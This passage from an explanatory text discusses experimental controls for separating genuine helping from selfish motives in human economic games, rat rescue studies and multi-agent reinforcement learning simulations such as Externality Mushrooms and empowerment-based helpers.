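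The selfish agents in this comparison must already know how to clean, and both groups need enough training at each new payoff for old habits to fade. Otherwise the experimenter may mistake slow learning for generosity.

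## Separating motives in experiments on people and animals

Researchers cannot switch off the social instincts of a person or an animal, so they change the situation. They offer an easier way to get whatever a selfish helper wants, take away what it gains by helping, or replace the recipient with a computer or an object. After either of the first two changes, a selfish helper should stop helping, while one that cares about the recipient should continue. A caring helper has no reason to help a computer or an object, so any help that continues after the third change must have another cause.

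### Escaping another person's distress

Batson and Shaw (1991) point out that even a soldier who dives on a grenade to save comrades could have selfish reasons. The soldier may want to avoid guilt and shame, may hope for admiration or a reward in the next life, or may have misjudged the danger. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent years testing whether selfish motives like these explain why people who feel empathy for someone are more likely to help. His own hypothesis was that empathy produces a genuine wish for the other person to be better off.

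One selfish explanation for helping is that it ends the unpleasant experience of watching someone suffer. An agent with Byrnes's Sympathy Reward could have the same motive, because it can end the unpleasantness by looking away. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes a test that varies how easily a witness can leave without helping. Witnesses who want relief for themselves should help less when leaving is easy, while those who want the other person's suffering to end should help just as much, because leaving does nothing for the sufferer.

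Batson and four colleagues ran such a test in 1981 with 44 female students. Each student watched a woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they didn't help, some students had to watch only the first two of ten rounds, while others had to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers told some students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and told others that they were quite different.

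| | Offered to help, easy escape | Offered to help, difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most students helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but when she seemed similar, most helped either way. Each group had only 11 students, so the gap between 91% and 82% is a difference of one student.

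But a student who walked out might still have felt guilty about Elaine. *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, 1997) describes later experiments that tested whether disapproval, guilt, shame, sadness or the pleasure of sharing someone's relief could explain the helping instead. Batson's hypothesis generally survived. In one experiment on disapproval, participants believed that nobody, including the person in need, would ever know if they refused. Those who felt more empathy still offered more help.

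Robert Cialdini's group accepted that the individual experiments were rigorous but objected to the overall strategy. Each experiment ruled out one selfish motive in one situation, but a different selfish motive could have driven the behavior there. For example, guilt might matter in a setting designed to exclude disapproval, and sadness in one designed to exclude guilt. The experimenter who removed trade, reputation and protection from a simulated world one at a time had the same problem. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that a fair test has to address several selfish motives at once.

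They also proposed a motive that Batson's experiments had not excluded. People who take someone's perspective, or feel close to them, may see part of themselves in that person, so helping that person is partly helping themselves. The researchers called this feeling "oneness". In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member who had just lost their apartment. The students chose among seven levels of help, starting with none, and rated their oneness, empathic concern, sadness and distress. Across three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the analysis accounted for oneness.

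Batson had already answered earlier versions of this idea. He doubted that people ever really merge with others "except perhaps in some mystical states" and argued that attachment may even sharpen the sense of being separate. The new data don't settle the matter, because the students in the first study only said what they would do, and the researchers measured oneness rather than varying it directly. Someone who loves a sister will report both concern and oneness, and it is hard to tell from a statistical analysis which of the two leads them to offer her a place to stay.

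Much of this dispute disappears for simulated agents. An agent with the reward e_A + w·e_B counts B's payoff towards its own reward, and the code is the same whether the designer calls w altruism or oneness. But the objection to testing one motive at a time applies to them in full.

### Generosity towards computers

Economists encountered this problem in public-goods games, in which players divide tokens between a private account and a common pot. In Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), groups of five played ten rounds, and each player received 60 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if it went into the pot. Contributing a token cost the player half a cent and brought the other four two cents in total. A selfish player should therefore contribute nothing, but a player who values a cent for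 any other member at more than a quarter of a cent for themselves should contribute everything.

People in public goods games usually start by contributing about half their tokens, and by the tenth round they contribute 15–25%. They could be giving out of kindness or because they are confused about how to make the most money. The two are easy to mix up because the best selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so a confused player can only err by giving too much, which looks like generosity.

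Andreoni dealt with this by removing the group's gain from cooperating. In one condition, players were paid according to their rank in the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner in the game down to 65 cents for the lowest. Players still ranked highest by contributing nothing, but the total prize money was fixed. In another condition, players saw their rank but kept their ordinary earnings, which separated the effect of knowing their rank from the effect of being paid by it. Each condition had 40 players, who changed groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

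In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban replaced the human recipients with computers for some students. Twenty students played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computers. These 32 knew that their partners were computers and that they couldn't change the computers' contributions. They also saw the computers' total before choosing.

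| Condition | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, ordinary pay | 56% | 27% | 44% |
| Five people, ordinary pay, rank shown | 46% | 9% | 23% |
| Five people, paid by rank | 33% | 5% | 13% |
| Four people | 62% | 51% | 53% |
| One person and three computers | 46% | 14% | 29% |

The percentages give the share of tokens that players contributed. Andreoni counted how many players contributed anything in each round, and from this attributed at least 43% of cooperation to kindness and at least 33% to confusion. The rest could have been either, because showing players their rank may have cleared up their confusion or turned their attention to winning. The method could also mistake kindness for confusion, as with one player paid by rank who began giving everything away halfway through to "give others a chance".

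In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, students contributed 54% as much with computers as with people, which suggests that about half of ordinary cooperation comes from confusion. That ratio fell with experience, from 74% in the first round to 27% in the last. The researchers warn that some students may have disbelieved the instructions, wanted to avoid looking greedy or tried to save the experimenter money. Playing with computers may also have made the incentives clearer than they are among people, which would make the estimate of confusion too low.

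Experimenters can also keep other people in the game but hide from players that their contributions benefit them. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a game in which players put virtual coins into a "black box" and get an uncertain return. In the original version, the players were unknowingly playing an ordinary public-goods game with one another. They put in 40–50% of their coins at first and about 15% by the sixteenth round, much the same as players who knew about the group. Trial-and-error learning could therefore produce the usual decline in contributions, even among people who don't know they are helping anyone.

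The black box also showed how long such learning can take. In a group of three, where each contributed coin returned 0.4 to every member, a player who kept all 20 coins earned 12 more than one who contributed them all. With a return of 0.8, the difference was only 4. Burton-Chellew and West used computer partners that contributed at random, which would typically shift a player's earnings by about 3 coins at the lower return and 7 at the higher one. The cost of contributing was therefore hard to notice at the higher return. After 16 rounds, players at that return were still contributing 9.4 coins on average, compared with 4.7 at the lower return. Other players who continued for 40 rounds ended at 6.2. An experimenter who stopped at round 16 might have mistaken the contributions for stable generosity.

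In public-goods experiments, conditional cooperators give more when others give more. They may match other people's contributions because they are unsure of the best choice, although many economists take the behaviour as a sign of fairness. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found the same types of player when the partners were computers, and found that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half of players still count as conditional cooperators when nobody else benefits.

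Defenders of social preferences explain the decline in contributions differently. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute it to people who are willing to match others but prefer to give slightly less. If everyone aims a little below the average, the average falls, even if nobody is confused. Estimates of how much learning contributes to the decline vary widely. Houser and Kurzban could explain all of it by falling confusion. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in their comment on that experiment, withheld the information players needed to understand the game and found that learning accounted for at least 41% of the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, ran an experiment with 616 participants that separated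 information about a player's own earnings from information about others' choices, and concluded that learning was more important.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied most directly in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They trained players more thoroughly before the game, and found that people contributed significantly more with people than with computers and that the mix of player types also differed. Only 2.5–4% of players failed a question about how to maximise earnings. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of players in the second study failed another question, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depended on what others gave. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative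 behavior*, add that the study had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that its players still gave substantial amounts to computers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may explain the giving to computers. If so, the players weren't confused, but they didn't necessarily want anyone to benefit, since people can follow a sharing rule even when sharing helps no one. Players gave more to people than to computers in both Houser and Kurzban's experiment and the new one, and this difference is much better evidence of a social motive than the total amount given.

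### Rats that free a cagemate

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate shut inside a small container. The free rat could release its cagemate by tipping the door aside. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were opening the door regularly, having taken about a week to learn how.

In the control conditions, some rats had an empty container and others had one with a toy rat inside. A third group had an empty container and a free cagemate behind a perforated screen, to test whether a companion out of reach was enough to make a rat open the door. Across the three groups, only 5 of 40 rats became regular openers. In another test, the free rats could open one container with a cagemate inside and another with five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly, and the released cagemates ate an average of 1.5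 chips.

A rat might free a trapped cagemate for the selfish reason that it wants company. To remove that reward, the researchers arranged the container so that the trapped rat could leave only into a separate arena. They tested nine rats for nearly two months, with a cagemate in the container for one part of that time and an empty container for the other. The rats kept opening the door for the cagemate but eventually stopped when the container was empty.

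But all nine rats had previously spent 12 days releasing cagemates that they could then meet. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* identifies this as a major confound, because the rats may have learned to open the door for company and then kept doing it. It reports that in 2014 Silberberg and colleagues tested rats without that experience, and these took significantly longer to open the door when release brought no contact. Rats that spent more time near the container opened it more often, and rats kept pushing at a door even when pushing never opened it. Opening the door may therefore have been a by-product of staying close to a cagemate.

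*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* replies with two kinds of evidence. Rats given an anxiety-reducing drug failed to release a trapped cagemate but still opened a container to get chocolate. If they had wanted company, they should have opened both. In an experiment by another group, rats opened a door for a cagemate stuck in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry. Company was available either way, so it can't explain the difference. The objection in *Critical issues* about the nine experienced rats would still hold, but the pool experiment doesn't depend on those rats.

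Neither result shows whose distress the helper wanted to end. The drug presumably calmed the free rat, which would reduce helping if the rat was trying to relieve its own distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accepted this ambiguity in 2011, concluding that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Batson's easy exit addresses this question. An experimenter could give the free rat a quiet compartment where it couldn't see, hear or smell the other rat, and check whether it still came out to open the door.

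Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the door with no cagemate inside. The rats then opened it more often and sooner with a cagemate inside than without one, so learning how the door worked doesn't fully explain the difference. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) found that rats that had practised with a trapped partner went on opening an empty box, which looks like habit. *The social life of Norway rats*, a review, argues that a desire for company is an unlikely explanation, because rats release partners even when contact is impossible, and only when those partners are stressed.

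*No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (2024) questions whether trapped rats are distressed and raises the possibility that free rats open the container because they like being inside it. In the original experiment, however, about 15% of sampled recordings with a trapped cagemate contained alarm calls, compared with 3–5% in the empty and toy conditions, so some stress seems likely. The pool is a better setting for future tests because a free rat is unlikely to open the door to get into the water.

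### Using the controls on simulated agents

The ease-of-escape design carries over well to a grid world. Suppose agent A loses 1 unit of reward by feeding its hungry neighbour B, and one kind of drive subtracts 2 from A's reward if A stays in B's sight without feeding it. Another kind subtracts 2 if B stays hungry, wherever A is. The experimenter then varies how much reward A loses by leaving the room.

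| A's drive | Leaving costs 0.2 | Leaving costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Penalty for seeing B hungry | Leaves | Feeds B |
| Penalty for B being hungry | Feeds B | Feeds B |

In a closed room, the two drives produce the same behaviour. Reading the code is a quicker way to tell which drive the agent has, but it doesn't show what the agent learned from that drive. To test what it learned, the experimenter can train A in closed rooms, stop all learning, and then add an exit. A student understands straight away what it means to leave, but A may ignore the exit because it has never used one. A therefore needs practice with doors while B is absent, much as Blystad and colleagues taught their rats to use the door first. A also needs some memory to tell an empty corridor from one with a hungry neighbour round the corner.

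The simulated equivalent of the separate exit for released rats is a sealed room where a rescued B can live but can't trade, return help or defend A. The room should also keep B out of any later episode with A. Simulated agents don't enjoy company unless the designer writes a reward for it, so part of the rat dispute never arises. But an agent can learn from experience that B is useful, even if no line of code marks B that way. The sealed room removes this payoff, so the experimenter doesn't have to find every way B might repay A. It can remove too much if the drive depends on B's reactions, since an agent with an approval drive gets nothing from a B it can no longer see.

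Andreoni's payment by rank is riskier to copy. A programmer might imitate it by rewarding A for its lead over B, e_A − e_B, which cancels any gain from mutual cooperation. In the food-sharing example, where A gives up 1 and B gains 3, helping would then reduce A's reward by 4. A sympathy drive that adds 1.5 wouldn't offset this loss, so a working drive would appear to have no effect. The change removes the selfish reason to help, but it also rewards A for B's losses.

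To replace the recipient, the experimenter can put a crate where B usually stands. The crate accepts food but is never hungry, so a drive that responds to hunger has nothing to respond to. An agent that gives to the crate as readily as to B may be acting from habit, or may have a bonus for handing things over. The comparison is meaningful only if the agent can tell the crate from B. Houser and Kurzban could tell students that their partners were computers, but a reinforcement learner can learn that the crate is different only by giving to it and getting no reward from its drive. If it keeps learning, it will eventually stop giving, even if it first treated the crate exactly like B. The experimenter should therefore record its first choices with learning switched off, then switch learning on and measure how quickly they change.

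An experimenter can tell a language model in the prompt that its partner is a script and gains nothing from gifts. The model may still share because it misread the prompt, doubts it, or follows a norm learned from human writing, so the results would be as open to dispute as those of Wang and colleagues.

Confusion has a simulated counterpart in random exploration. If an agent has food to give and chooses at random among five actions 10% of the time, it will give food away on about 2% of steps even if it has learned never to do so. As in the public-goods game, these errors can only make the agent look more generous. Switching exploration off during tests removes these gifts. Adding an action that discards food, with the same loss to A, can help identify other gifts made without concern for B. If A discards food as often as it gives it to B, the gifts aren't evidence of concern.

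Burton-Chellew and West mention another check, a version of the game in which players earn more by contributing, so both selfish and generous players should give everything. Many people still hold back at first. In a simulation, the experimenter can make helping increase the helper's own net reward and measure how often selfish agents fail to help. If they still miss a fifth of their chances after training, they are poor learners, and any help they give when helping isn't rewarded could also be a mistake.

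The anxiety drug corresponds to setting w to zero, and the chocolate test to checking that the agent can still find its own food. The simulation isolates the drive much better, because a drug can affect a rat's alertness and movement as well as its distress. But an agent trained without a drive also receives a less varied reward signal, which can change how it explores and learns. A sham drive fed with irrelevant information controls for this.

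## Simulations in which helping is costly or unrewarded

Researchers who study people and animals have to work around relationships and motives that already exist. A programmer can instead build a world in which a selfish agent has no reason to help, and then add the social drive. In the running example, such a world has a return p of zero and a cost c above zero. Both numbers need checking, because an unintended payoff is easy to miss in the code.

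### A checklist for unrewarded helping

Each condition below removes one or more of the payoffs described earlier.

| Condition | Payoff it removes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A's reward depends only on its own food and safety | Shared rewards | Give B food directly. A's reward shouldn't change. |
| A meets each partner once | Repeated play | Search the logs for pairs that met twice. |
| Partners can't recognise A or learn what it did before | Reputation | Train a classifier to guess, from what the next partner observes, whether A helped last time. It should do no better than chance. |
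| B can't give A anything or take anything away | Repayment and punishment | Replace B with an agent trained to hurt A, then with one trained to enrich it. Neither should affect A's reward. |
| B's fate doesn't affect A's episode or later prospects | Useful partners and episode-ending rules | Remove B at random moments and compare A's later rewards and the episode's length. |
| Helping costs A something and brings it no benefit of its own | By-products | Let selfish agents use the helping action with B absent. Once trained, they should stop using it. |

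The experimenter can also check all the conditions together by copying the simulation. Just before A decides, the program saves the full state of the world. It forces A to help in one copy and to refuse in the other, then runs both to the end with the same random numbers. The average difference in A's own discounted reward, helping minus refusing, is p − c. If c is 1 and A gets nothing back for helping, the difference should be −1. If the difference is −0.4, A is getting 0.6 back, and the checks in the table can help find the source.

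This comparison misses anything that happens between episodes. If B is still learning, the way A treats it in one episode can change how it plays in later ones, even if B starts every episode with an empty memory. A large pool of partners that have stopped learning avoids this. Partners that are copies of A need particular care, because *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) warns that training an agent only against copies of itself skews its incentives. The agents in that study played about half of their episodes against other members of the population.

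### Costs in food, time and risk

Food is the easiest sacrifice to control, because the program can deduct a fixed amount of reward whenever A hands some over. Lost time and added risk are more realistic but harder to measure.

If A normally collects 0.1 units of food per step, it gives up about 1 unit by standing still for ten steps to help. Early in training, before A has learned to find food, it gives up nothing by standing still. A may form a habit of helping during this period and take a long time to lose it.

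An agent's expected loss from a risk is its chance of dying multiplied by the value of the rest of its life. With γ = 0.99 and 0.1 units of food per step, an indefinitely long life has a value of 10, so a 10% risk of death means an expected loss of 1. With ten steps left in the episode, the same risk means a loss of less than 0.1. An agent with a weak drive may therefore seem braver as the end approaches. If dead agents return at once with full stores, the expected loss is almost zero, however dangerous the risk looks on screen.

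### Raising the cost until helping stops

The experimenter can use the rule p + wb > c to measure the drive as well as detect it. They hold the benefit at b = 3 and the return at p = 0, and raise the cost c from 0 to 3.

| Weight on B's benefit | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 3 | Stops helping at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | Indifferent | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
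| w = 0.25 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0.75 |
| w = 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent | No | No | 1.5 |

Each agent switches at c = p + wb. With p = 0, dividing the switching point by 3 gives the weight w.

A test at any single cost would have missed some of these differences. At c = 0.5, the two agents with a drive look equally generous, and at c = 1, the weaker of them looks selfish.

A single helping rate is even less informative if agents choose somewhat at random, as many trained policies do. A common model gives the probability of helping as

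1 / (1 + e^((c − p − wb)/τ)),

where a larger τ means noisier choices. At c = 1, an agent with w = 0.25 and τ = 0.5 helps 38% of the time. So does a selfish agent with τ = 2. Their switching points, where each helps half the time, are still 0.75 and 0.

Comparing switching points also guards against a payoff that the checklist missed. If the environment gives helpers an unnoticed reward of 0.4, the three agents switch at 0.4, 1.15 and 1.9. Each estimate is 0.4 too high, but subtracting the selfish agent's switching point from the other two still gives 0.75 and 1.5. The sweep should start slightly below zero, with a small reward for helping, because a hidden penalty for helping would move the selfish agent's switching point below zero.

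Varying the cost c from episode to episode and showing it to the agent takes the least training, because one policy then covers the whole range. An experimenter who instead retrains the agents at each cost should run the sweep in both directions. Agents that stop helping when the cost rises to 1.5 but resume only when it falls to 0.8 are acting partly from habit. Repeating the sweep with a smaller benefit to the recipient then distinguishes sympathy from a fixed bonus for giving, because only a sympathetic agent should stop helping at a lower cost than before.

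### Externality Mushrooms

Externality Mushrooms, a game in the Melting Pot suite, looks like a ready-made test of costly helping. (An externality is an effect on others that the person causing it neither pays for nor gets paid for.) Five agents walk around eating mushrooms. A red one gives the eater 1 point. A green one gives 2 points, divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points, divided among the four agents other than the eater. After eating a green or blue mushroom, an agent is frozen while it digests. An orange mushroom takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25.

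Eating a blue mushroom may not be the pure sacrifice it seems, because it also makes new mushrooms grow. According to Madhushani and colleagues, any red, green or blue mushroom releases three red spores when eaten, each with a 25% chance of growing. Green and blue mushrooms also release three green spores with a 40% chance each, and a blue one releases a blue spore with a 60% chance.

These numbers let us estimate what each choice eventually brings the eater. If the five agents share the new mushrooms evenly, a new red mushroom is worth 0.2 to A on average. A green one is worth 0.4 to A, whoever eats it. A blue one is worth 0.6 on average, because A gets 0.75 when another agent eats it, which happens four times out of five.

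| A eats | New mushrooms, on average | A's points at once | After one round of regrowth | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 red | 1 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Green | 0.75 red, 1.2 green | 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.90 |
| Blue | 0.75 red, 1.2 green, 0.6 blue | 0 | 0.99 | 2.45 |

After two rounds, the selfish-looking choice is the worst of the three for the eater. This arithmetic shows that p is far from zero, but it doesn't prove that a selfish agent should eat blue mushrooms, because it leaves out discounting, digestion, spoilage and the limited space on the map, all of which reduce the later returns.

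Willis and colleagues found the same kind of hidden return when they trained agents. Selfish agents trained directly in the full group ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and scored poorly. Those that had first trained in smaller groups ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others and scored better. In smaller groups, each agent gets a larger share of a green mushroom's points, so the benefit is easier to discover. The researchers concluded that eating green mushrooms is the best strategy even for a selfish agent, because it leads the others to eat more green mushrooms later. Adding reward exchange to these agents slightly lowered the group's total. The total was highest with one defector in the group, so the game didn't meet the researchers' definition of a social dilemma. They note that this wasn't obvious from its design.

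The regrowth also makes a selfish agent's best choice depend on its partners. Madhushani and colleagues compare the game to chicken. If the others eat green and blue mushrooms, a selfish agent does best to eat red ones, but if the others all eat red, it should eat green, because otherwise the mushrooms run out. In their experiment, five agents trained together with different drives. Each agent's reward was

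r cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r is its own reward, r̄ is the average reward of the others, and the angle θ sets how much it cares about them. The angles were −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°, running from mildly spiteful to indifferent to its own reward. Agents with low angles ate red and even orange mushrooms, while those with high angles ate more green and blue ones. A group of five selfish agents, by contrast, all ate in much the same way.

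The order is consistent with the drive. If only immediate points count, a blue mushroom is worth more to an agent than a red one when 0.75 sin θ > cos θ, which requires an angle above about 53°. Three of the five agents were above that, but the gap between 0° and 60° is too wide to show at what angle agents switch. The selfish agent in the mixed group also had generous partners that kept the mushrooms growing, so it had more reason to eat red ones than it would have had among selfish partners. A fair comparison needs selfish agents that have the same partners as the agents with the drive.

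To turn the game into a test of unrewarded helping, the designer can make mushrooms grow at a fixed rate, whatever the agents eat. The remaining problem is the time that digestion takes. Agapiou and colleagues give the digestion time of a blue mushroom as 10 steps, while Madhushani and colleagues, who used the game unmodified, give it as 15. If A needs five steps to reach each mushroom, it could eat three red ones in the time a blue one takes at 10 steps, and four at 15. A blue mushroom gives the others 3 points in total, so for A to choose it, the weight A puts on their points relative to its own must be more than 1 at 10 steps and more than 1.33 at 15. At 15 steps, even an agent that valued everyone equally would leave the blue mushrooms alone, so doing so would not be a sign of selfishness. The experimenter should take such numbers from the code used to run the simulation.

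In the *SocialJax* version of the game, Guo and colleagues count blue mushrooms to measure willingness to sacrifice. The count was 4.07 for selfish agents with individual rewards, 12.33 for agents with a strongly altruistic drive and 19.55 for agents with a common reward. The selfish agents' count is the baseline, so only the amount above 4.07 can be evidence for the drive. Reward exchange did help in this version, raising the group's return from 232 to 415. That may be because these selfish agents had not trained in smaller groups first and so had more left to discover, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

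Guo and colleagues also varied the strength of the drive while keeping the environment fixed, which complements a cost sweep. The group's return rose from 5.94 at an angle of 0° to 291.55 at 45° and 400.85 at 90°. The researchers call the agents at 0° individualistic, but these agents were not a selfish baseline. Their drive subtracts a penalty for any difference between a target and the ratio of the others' reward to the agent's own. At 0° the target is for the others to get nothing, so the drive penalizes the agent whenever they earn something. This probably explains why the group earned so much less than the 232 that ordinary selfish agents earned. A sweep of drive strength should start with the drive's weight at zero, which isn't always the same as setting its target to "selfish".

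### Helping by widening another agent's choices

A sympathy drive requires information about how B is doing. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) built agents that help without knowing what the other agent wants. Their helper gets reward when another agent, the leader, has more options. This relies on instrumental convergence, the observation that agents with very different goals tend to need the same means. An open door, for example, is useful both for reaching food and for escaping danger.

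The researchers tried three measures of choice. The simplest, discrete choice, counts the states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. Entropic choice measures how widely the leader's likely future states are spread. Immediate choice considers only the leader's next action, so estimating it takes much less computation.

A closed door illustrates the first two. If the leader can reach 10 squares with the door closed and 30 with it open, opening it triples the discrete choice. If the leader is equally likely to end up on any reachable square, the entropy rises from log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) to log₂ 30 (4.91 bits). A helper gets no reward for opening the door if it looks too few steps ahead for the leader to pass through.

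The helpers learned to open doors and to keep out of the leader's way at a dead end. The researchers also tested them in a foraging game and in a game of tag, where the leader has to escape pursuers and the helper can protect it. They compared the helpers with Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method based on a similar idea, and with agents trained to cooperate using the leader's actual goals. The helpers performed about as well as these cooperative agents, and in some cases better.

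This is good evidence that a drive can produce helping with no payoff from the environment. The helper had no food or points of its own to gain or lose, so p and c were both zero. In the cost sweep, even the weakest drive produces helping at that point, so the experiment shows that the drive favors helping but not how strong it is. An experimenter could measure its strength by giving the helper its own food and taking some away when it opens the door. In the example above, opening the door adds 1.58 bits, so a helper that values each bit at w should open it for a loss of up to 1.58w.

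Giving the leader more choice can also fail to improve its welfare. Franzmeyer and colleagues report a case in which the helper blocks the leader's path. A drive to increase the leader's options can produce that result if the leader's goal lies in a narrow passage, because the leader has fewer options there than in the open room. The helper would then gain reward by keeping the leader from the goal. Opening a door to an empty room also earns the helper reward but does the leader no good. The experimenter should therefore record the leader's own reward as well as its options.

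Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) later examined how such a helper affects third parties, using 106 layouts in which an assistant that increases a user's empowerment reduces a bystander's. Making the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander received more reward and the user less than with the original assistant. In one layout, where the user had to collect a key before reaching the goal, the new assistant stopped disempowering the bystander. The user did significantly worse with the new assistant, but both user and bystander did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

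Agent A may help agent B by taking food from a third agent, C. A test with only A and B can't reveal this kind of harm, and a count of helpful acts would record only the food that B received.

### Weak drives and acts that agents never try

When helping requires a large sacrifice, a simulation can fail to reveal a weak but real drive to help. Such a drive could still matter a great deal in other settings, since much everyday kindness requires almost no sacrifice.

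By lowering the cost of helping, the experimenter can detect weaker drives, but only up to a point. If refusing saves A only 0.02, a learner may not notice the saving amid the random variation in its rewards, and selfish agents will keep helping by accident. The players in the black-box game had the same difficulty when contributing cost them little. The experimenter can raise the benefit instead. At c = 1 and b = 30, any weight above 1/30 should produce help, and selfish agents still lose a full point by helping. This assumes that the drive grows in proportion to the benefit, which isn't true of every drive a designer might write.

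Conversely, agents may never discover helping. The drive rewards A only after B benefits, which in a gridworld may take many moves. With five actions to choose from, an agent acting at random completes a particular sequence of six moves once in 15,625 attempts, and a particular sequence of ten once in nearly ten million. Agents with a good drive may therefore never receive any reward from it, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the drive doesn't work.

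Selfish agents can miss a hidden payoff in the same way, as they did in Externality Mushrooms, which makes the selfish baseline misleading. Forcing an agent to help in one copy of a world and not to help in another can reveal a payoff that no selfish agent has found, as long as the copies run long enough and the other agents respond as trained ones would.

Practice helps with both failures. The experimenter can first train all agents, with and without the drive, to carry food to an empty box for points. Once they do this reliably, the experimenter stops the points and replaces the box with B. Every agent now knows how to help, so later differences in behaviour probably reflect different motives. The agents without the drive then need enough further training to lose the habit of delivering food.

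### When selection removes the drive

The last objection is that if helping doesn't benefit the helper, a process that favours successful agents will eliminate the helpers. This matters to experimenters who let a drive evolve, and also to those who select agents without thinking of it as evolution.

In a large population with random partners, helpers and selfish agents receive the same amount of help on average, so each act of helping leaves a helper c behind. If r is a helper's probability of meeting a helpful partner minus a selfish agent's, a helper receives rb more help on average, and helpers do better only if rb > c. In the running example, r has to be above 1/3, and under random matching it is zero.

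Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, tested several ways of evolving a social drive in Clean Up and in a harvest game. They drew five agents for each episode from a population of 50. Each agent learned by reinforcement from its environment payoff plus the output of a tiny neural network, the reward network, which took in how much each agent had recently earned. On a slower timescale, the program copied the fitter reward networks and mutated their weights. Fitness counted only apples and fines, so a drive couldn't spread just by adding to its agent's reward.

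| Partners | Reward network | Fitness of the reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | No apples in Clean Up, about 400 in the harvest game |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in the harvest game |
| Similarly cooperative | None | – | The same as with random partners |
| Similarly cooperative | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high returns |
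| Random | Shared by all five players | The group's total return | Very high returns |

A group gets the 400 apples in the harvest game by picking everything as fast as it can. In the second row, agents could have evolved a social drive, but their reward networks mostly evolved to be selfish. The best groups did about as well as those with the inequity-averse drive that Hughes and colleagues wrote by hand.

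Both successful schemes gave the drive an advantage that ordinary individual selection doesn't provide. In the first, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. It measured cooperation in Clean Up by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning, and in the harvest game by how far an agent's return fell below the average. Cooperators therefore met other cooperators, and r was well above zero. The researchers acknowledge that honest signals like these are not normally available to agents in such games.

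In the second scheme, all five players in an episode had the same reward network, so generous and selfish drives never competed in the same game. Each network's fitness was the group's total return. In the food-sharing example, an act of helping adds b − c = 2 to that total, so selection favours a drive that produces helping. The policies were still selected on each agent's own return, but they also learned from the shared drive during their lifetimes. Selecting drives on the group's return is again a form of shared reward, but it affects which drives survive instead of what an agent receives in an episode.

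The evolved drives still count as drives in the sense used here because agents received reward from terms that depended on others. In Clean Up, finding other agents' rewards rewarding seems to have been enough. In the harvest game, the two main weights in the network were large and had opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a more complex preference that may have helped prevent overharvesting. But the agents knew one another's rewards exactly and could fine one another, so they weren't cooperating in a world where p was zero. The experiment shows that a social drive can evolve if selection rewards the group or sorts the helpers together, but it doesn't support the idea that one would evolve among randomly matched individuals selected for their own success.

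To test what a given drive does, the experimenter should fix the drive's weight, w, and keep it out of any automatic search. Many training programs repeatedly copy the settings of the highest-scoring agents. If w is one of those settings and agents are scored on their own food, w will tend to drift towards zero or below.

Selection can also happen after training. In twenty runs with the drive on and scripted recipients, ten agents might learn to share and end up with less food than the ten that don't. A researcher who discarded the ten lowest-scoring runs as training failures, as would be natural with ordinary reinforcement learners, would be left with ten selfish agents and report that the drive has no effect.

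## Switching the drive on, off and scrambled in a food-sharing test

Brown capuchin monkeys sometimes share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated a small version of this situation and compared agents with and without a social drive. Their equations are simple enough to check by hand for hidden payoffs in the environment.

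### Two actions and four kinds of agent

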